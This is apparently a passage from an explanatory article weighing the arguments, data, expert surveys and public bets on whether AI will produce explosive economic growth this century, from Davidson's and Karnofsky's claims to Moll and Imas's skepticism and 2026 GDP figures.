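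Another reviewer argued that people work less as they get richer. If productivity rose by 30% a year and a third of the gain went into wages, living standards would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would be four times as well off by 35 and might well retire. Others might work 15 hours a week. If the supply of labour and capital fell as fast as productivity rose, output might not grow at all. This objection is strong if AI makes human workers much more productive but weaker if AI can work without them, because output would then depend more on how much people wanted to consume and invest than on how long they worked.

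The same reviewer also expected demand to slow growth. If people spend half their money on goods whose productivity rises by 50% a year and half on goods whose productivity rises by 10%, average growth is 30%. As the first group gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and once that share falls to a tenth, average growth is only 14%. The reviewer put the chance of explosive productivity growth at perhaps 20%, even if AI could do every human task, but the chance of explosive output growth at close to zero.

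Davidson replied that there is plenty of unmet demand. World output per person was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services. Bringing everyone up to that level in 18 years would mean annual growth of about 30%. The reviewer accepted that billions of poor people might keep demand high for a long time, but doubted that the spending of the very rich was a good guide. Jeff Bezos doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators as an ordinary American, and much of what the rich buy is expensive because it takes so much human labour.

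In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* (November 2023), Samuel Hammond called Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review useful thought experiments with limited methods. He argued that the difficulty of sustaining even 3% growth in a rich economy should make people doubt much higher rates. That difficulty is good evidence about economies that depend on human researchers, but Davidson was asking what happens when they no longer do. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, argues more generally that every growth model leaves things out, and that an omission that was harmless in explaining the 20th century might matter a great deal in an economy run by machines.

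### Moll and Imas on the next 15 years

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept much more of the case for AI than most of these critics do. They believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and grant that a standard textbook growth model can turn it into an explosion in output. Normally each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many workers to use the machines. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, that limit weakens or disappears.

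They doubt that this will happen soon, because they think double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines can produce, instead of shifting their spending to things that need human contact, messy work or scarce materials.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
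4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The second assumption is Benjamin Jones's bottleneck argument in another form. The third reflects an old worry about automation, that the workers who lose their wages are also the customers. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's newsletter, traces this worry to the writer Martin Ford.

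Probably not all five assumptions are necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's second calculation reached 30% growth with no improvement in technology, provided digital workers were cheap enough. The first two assumptions are harder to do without, and the two sides disagree about them most. Epoch AI's model produced very fast growth from partial automation, while Moll and Imas expect the tasks that remain unautomated, and the time it takes to automate the others, to hold the economy back.

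*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Moll and Imas cite, models the years to 2030 and shows how much the speed of automation matters. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15%. The scenarios illustrate what different rates of progress would mean, and the abstract gives no probabilities for them.

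Moll and Imas suggest thinking about how much richer people will become before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6% a year. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make the economy a hundred times its original size. Since growth would probably rise gradually from about 2%, reaching either size within 15 years would require even faster growth in the later years. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy.

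They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and decline to call this a forecast. They have also bet money against very fast growth in the United States through 2033. They explicitly leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100. Karnofsky's claim was about the whole century, most of which lies beyond the period they discuss.

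## Growth data, forecasts and bets from 2021 to December 2026

World output grew by roughly 6.5% in 2021, the year of Karnofsky's essay, but most of that was recovery from the pandemic. Output had fallen by about 3% in 2020, so growth averaged less than 2% a year over the two years. It was about 3.5% in both 2022 and 2023 and a little over 3% in 2024.

In its October 2026 outlook, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put global growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). On 4 December, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, as Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports. Both organisations think the AI boom has partly offset the damage from this year's jump in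 energy prices.

The IMF's figures for advanced economies are closer to what Karnofsky meant by frontier growth. These economies grew 2.0% in 2025, and the IMF expects 2.1% in 2026 and 1.9% in 2027. The 2% rate in his calculation therefore still describes the richest countries well, and there is no sign yet of explosion or stagnation. If growth were following Roodman's curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, it would already be above 9% a year.

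### The American record

Faster growth from AI would probably show up early in the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, up from its first estimate of 3.4%. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributed the revision to consumer spending and business investment in software and AI infrastructure.

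An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. Output in those three months rose by about 1.1%. Quarterly figures also vary a lot, and the rate for the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2%. Over the four quarters to September 2026 the economy grew by about 2.2%, close to the 2.1% that Fox Business' *US economic growth bounces back* gives for 2025. The IMF expects growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

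Output per hour worked is a better guide to whether AI is making people more productive. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a respectable rate but at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

### Spending on AI and gains from using it

AI can add to GDP in two ways. Company spending on data centres, chips and software counts as investment straight away, and people who use the AI may later get more done in an hour. The case for explosive growth depends on the second effect, because companies will keep building data centres at this rate only if the AI brings in enough revenue to pay for more.

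Most of AI's measurable effect on GDP so far comes from building data centres, and economists disagree about its size. GDP counts what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. Suppose a data centre in Texas costs $100 million, of which $50 million goes on chips made in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million, but American GDP rises by only $50 million. The real share of imports may be higher. According to one estimate in Tom's Hardware, computing components account for as much as three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and most of that money goes abroad.

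Much of the disagreement over how much AI investment added to US growth in 2025 comes from how estimates treat imports. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the whole year, according to Gizmodo. The analyst Joseph Politano allowed for imports and estimated that it added 0.2 percentage points of the 2.2% growth. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated a much higher 0.97 points for the first three quarters. CFO Dive compares this with the 0.81 points that technology investment added in 2000, during the internet boom.

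Estimates for 2026 are closer together. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, estimated that spending on AI added about 0.73 points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter. Net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), so the contribution would have been larger without imports. For the year to the second quarter, the bank ING attributed half of US growth to technology investment on its broadest measure, 44% when it counted only computing equipment and software, and 36% when it also subtracted net imports. The Federal Reserve economists' estimate and ING's lowest figure both suggest that the boom accounts for about a third of US growth, or roughly 0.7 points a year.

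Imports matter less for Karnofsky's argument, which is about the world economy. A chip imported from Taiwan is subtracted from American GDP but added to Taiwan's as an export, so world GDP includes its full value. Even with that value included, world growth has stayed between 3 and 4%.

The gains from using AI are harder to find. The OECD thinks AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points if people use it more widely and intensively than they do now. Even at the top of that range, a rich country growing at 2% a year would grow at only 2.6%.

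### Why rapid progress in AI has not sped up growth

AI itself has improved quickly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, mostly in software, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length grows tenfold in a year, while the American economy grows by about 2%.

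Slow adoption explains part of the gap. According to the OECD, fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised their work around it. Soto and colleagues write that technologies of this kind usually bring better and cheaper products first, then investment and adoption by firms, and only then a measurable rise in productivity. If AI follows this pattern, little can be inferred from the present figures about growth in the 2030s.

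Bottlenecks could hold growth down even after firms have adopted AI. Software is a small part of the economy. If AI doubled the productivity of an industry that produced 5% of GDP, total output would rise once, by about 5%, and further growth would have to come from elsewhere. Growth will pick up as firms reorganise if slow adoption is holding it back, but may not pick up much if bottlenecks are. The figures up to 2026 fit both explanations, because few firms have yet reorganised.

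Another possibility is that people are already gaining a lot from AI in ways that GDP leaves out, such as free help from a chatbot. Moll and Imas accept that GDP may not capture all the benefits. But if growth were already explosive, with American output up 10% over the past year instead of 2%, the official figures would have missed 8% of an economy of about $30 trillion. That is $2.4 trillion, or about $7,000 per American. Unmeasured benefits probably make growth somewhat faster than it looks, but it is hard to believe they are anywhere near this large.

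### What forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the future of the US economy. The AI experts worked at AI companies or on AI policy. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026 with a grant from Open Philanthropy. Participants took eight hours on average to complete it.

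The median forecast for growth up to 2030 was about 2.5% a year in every group. That is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are nearer 2%, but close to the average of 2.39% for 2021 to 2025.

The survey also described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or even days. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

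The economists gave those answers before METR published its latest results. The 27-hour tasks in those results would take a person more than three working days, so the best models may be well on the way to the moderate scenario four years early. But METR's figure is for tasks that a model completes half the time, while the survey's standard was AI as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists might still put the odds of rapid progress above 14% if asked now.

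It is less clear that this would change their forecasts for growth, because even rapid progress made only a modest difference to them.

| Group | Growth in 2045–49, all things considered | Growth in 2045–49 with rapid AI progress | 80% range with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
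| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the experts' growth forecast under rapid progress as "around 4%", which seems to conflict with the economists' 3.5%. The abstract is probably describing all the experts together, since the medians for the three expert groups are 3.5%, 4.0% and 5.3%, and 4% is the middle one.

If growth rose gradually to 3.5%, the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than if growth stayed at 2.5%. But the United States grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, so the economists were forecasting growth similar to that of the postwar boom for a world where machines do most things better than people. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to affect productivity. Some also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages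 of energy and chips, and others thought GDP might be lower if many people stopped working.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people differ about growth mainly because they differ about how capable AI will become. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps start from different beliefs about how the world changes, which would explain why years of argument have persuaded so few of them. If so, further progress in AI will not settle the disagreement unless it also shows up in the growth figures.

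About 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups to correct for this, which made little difference. They also capped forecasts at 10% when they combined each group's answers into one distribution, though some experts had forecast much higher. The survey is therefore better evidence about the typical forecast than about the odds of explosive growth.

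### Forecasts from AI companies

People who work in AI often expect much faster growth, and Moll and Imas give several examples. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that growth could reach 30% or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the remark. Moll and Imas take the phrase to mean growth of 100% a year, but Douglas may have meant less, since an economy that doubles twice in ten years grows by only about 15% a year.

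Musk's near-term forecast is much more modest. In September 2026 he guessed that US growth in 2027 would be more than 3.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). This is well above most forecasts, but the US economy has often grown that fast.

Anthropic's economic model also gives more cautious projections than the company's chief executive does. It puts US GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion in a "modest" scenario and $44.4 trillion in an "extreme" one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026). The second figure is 30% higher, which would require growth to be about 7 points a year faster for four years. Moll and Imas point out that growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, has talked of $44 trillion by 2030, but only under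 conditions resembling a "singularity", meaning runaway technological change.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas drew four possible paths for US income per person up to 2050, according to Moneywise. Growth continues at 1.9% on the first path and rises to 2.1% with help from AI on the second, which makes annual income per person roughly $2,900 higher by 2050. The other two paths are a good singularity and a bad one, which resemble Karnofsky's explosion and collapse.

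### The 2033 bet

In August 2026 several people agreed to bet on whether US growth will rise sharply by the end of 2033. Moll published the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen also bet on fast growth, staking $25,000 each against Andrew Ho's $200,000.

The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession would therefore not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics later include AI systems in the population. The parties will adjust the stakes for inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay his $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

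A later press summary, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), gives different names and amounts. In it, MacAskill and Dwarkesh Patel are betting on fast growth, Robin Hanson is betting against it, and Moll stands to win $20,000 or lose $80,000. Neither Patel nor Hanson appears in the August terms. Patel may have joined later with the same $10,000 stake as MacAskill, which would explain the different amounts, since it would double both of Moll's. If so, Patel has bet on fast growth within a few years of proposing the simmer, though he had always allowed that AI might rule that future out.

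Both versions have odds of four to one. At those odds, a bet on fast growth breaks even on average when the chance of fast growth is 20%, so presumably MacAskill thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower. But money may be worth less to people already made much richer by an economic explosion, in which case MacAskill's side would want better odds than their beliefs alone suggest. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted the terms and sided with Moll, but treated the disagreement as genuine.

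The bet's threshold, a single year of 15% growth, is well below the usual definition of explosive growth. But Moll would win even if incomes grew by 10% every year until 2033, which would amaze most economists. His win also wouldn't settle whether explosive growth will happen later this century.

A longer bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders comes closer to Karnofsky's claim. Barnett wins if world output rises at least 30% above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043, or if world energy use makes a similar jump, according to Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* in Bet On It. Caplan offered to bet against Barnett on the same theme, though he said he hoped to lose.

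### Karnofsky since 2021

Karnofsky was still discussing the idea of a most important century in August 2025, on an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast with that title. He now works at Anthropic, which gives him a professional stake in the technology he expected to transform the economy.

The growth figures since 2021 are a weak test of Karnofsky's forecast. He had given sufficiently powerful AI only about even odds of arriving by 2060, so several more years of 2% growth would have surprised neither him nor someone who thought he was wrong. METR's results are more relevant to his forecast, because he gave odds on when AI would be able to transform the economy but no date by which growth had to rise. The speed of AI progress since 2025 makes his dates look more plausible, and perhaps too late. Economists still dispute whether such AI would also produce explosive growth.
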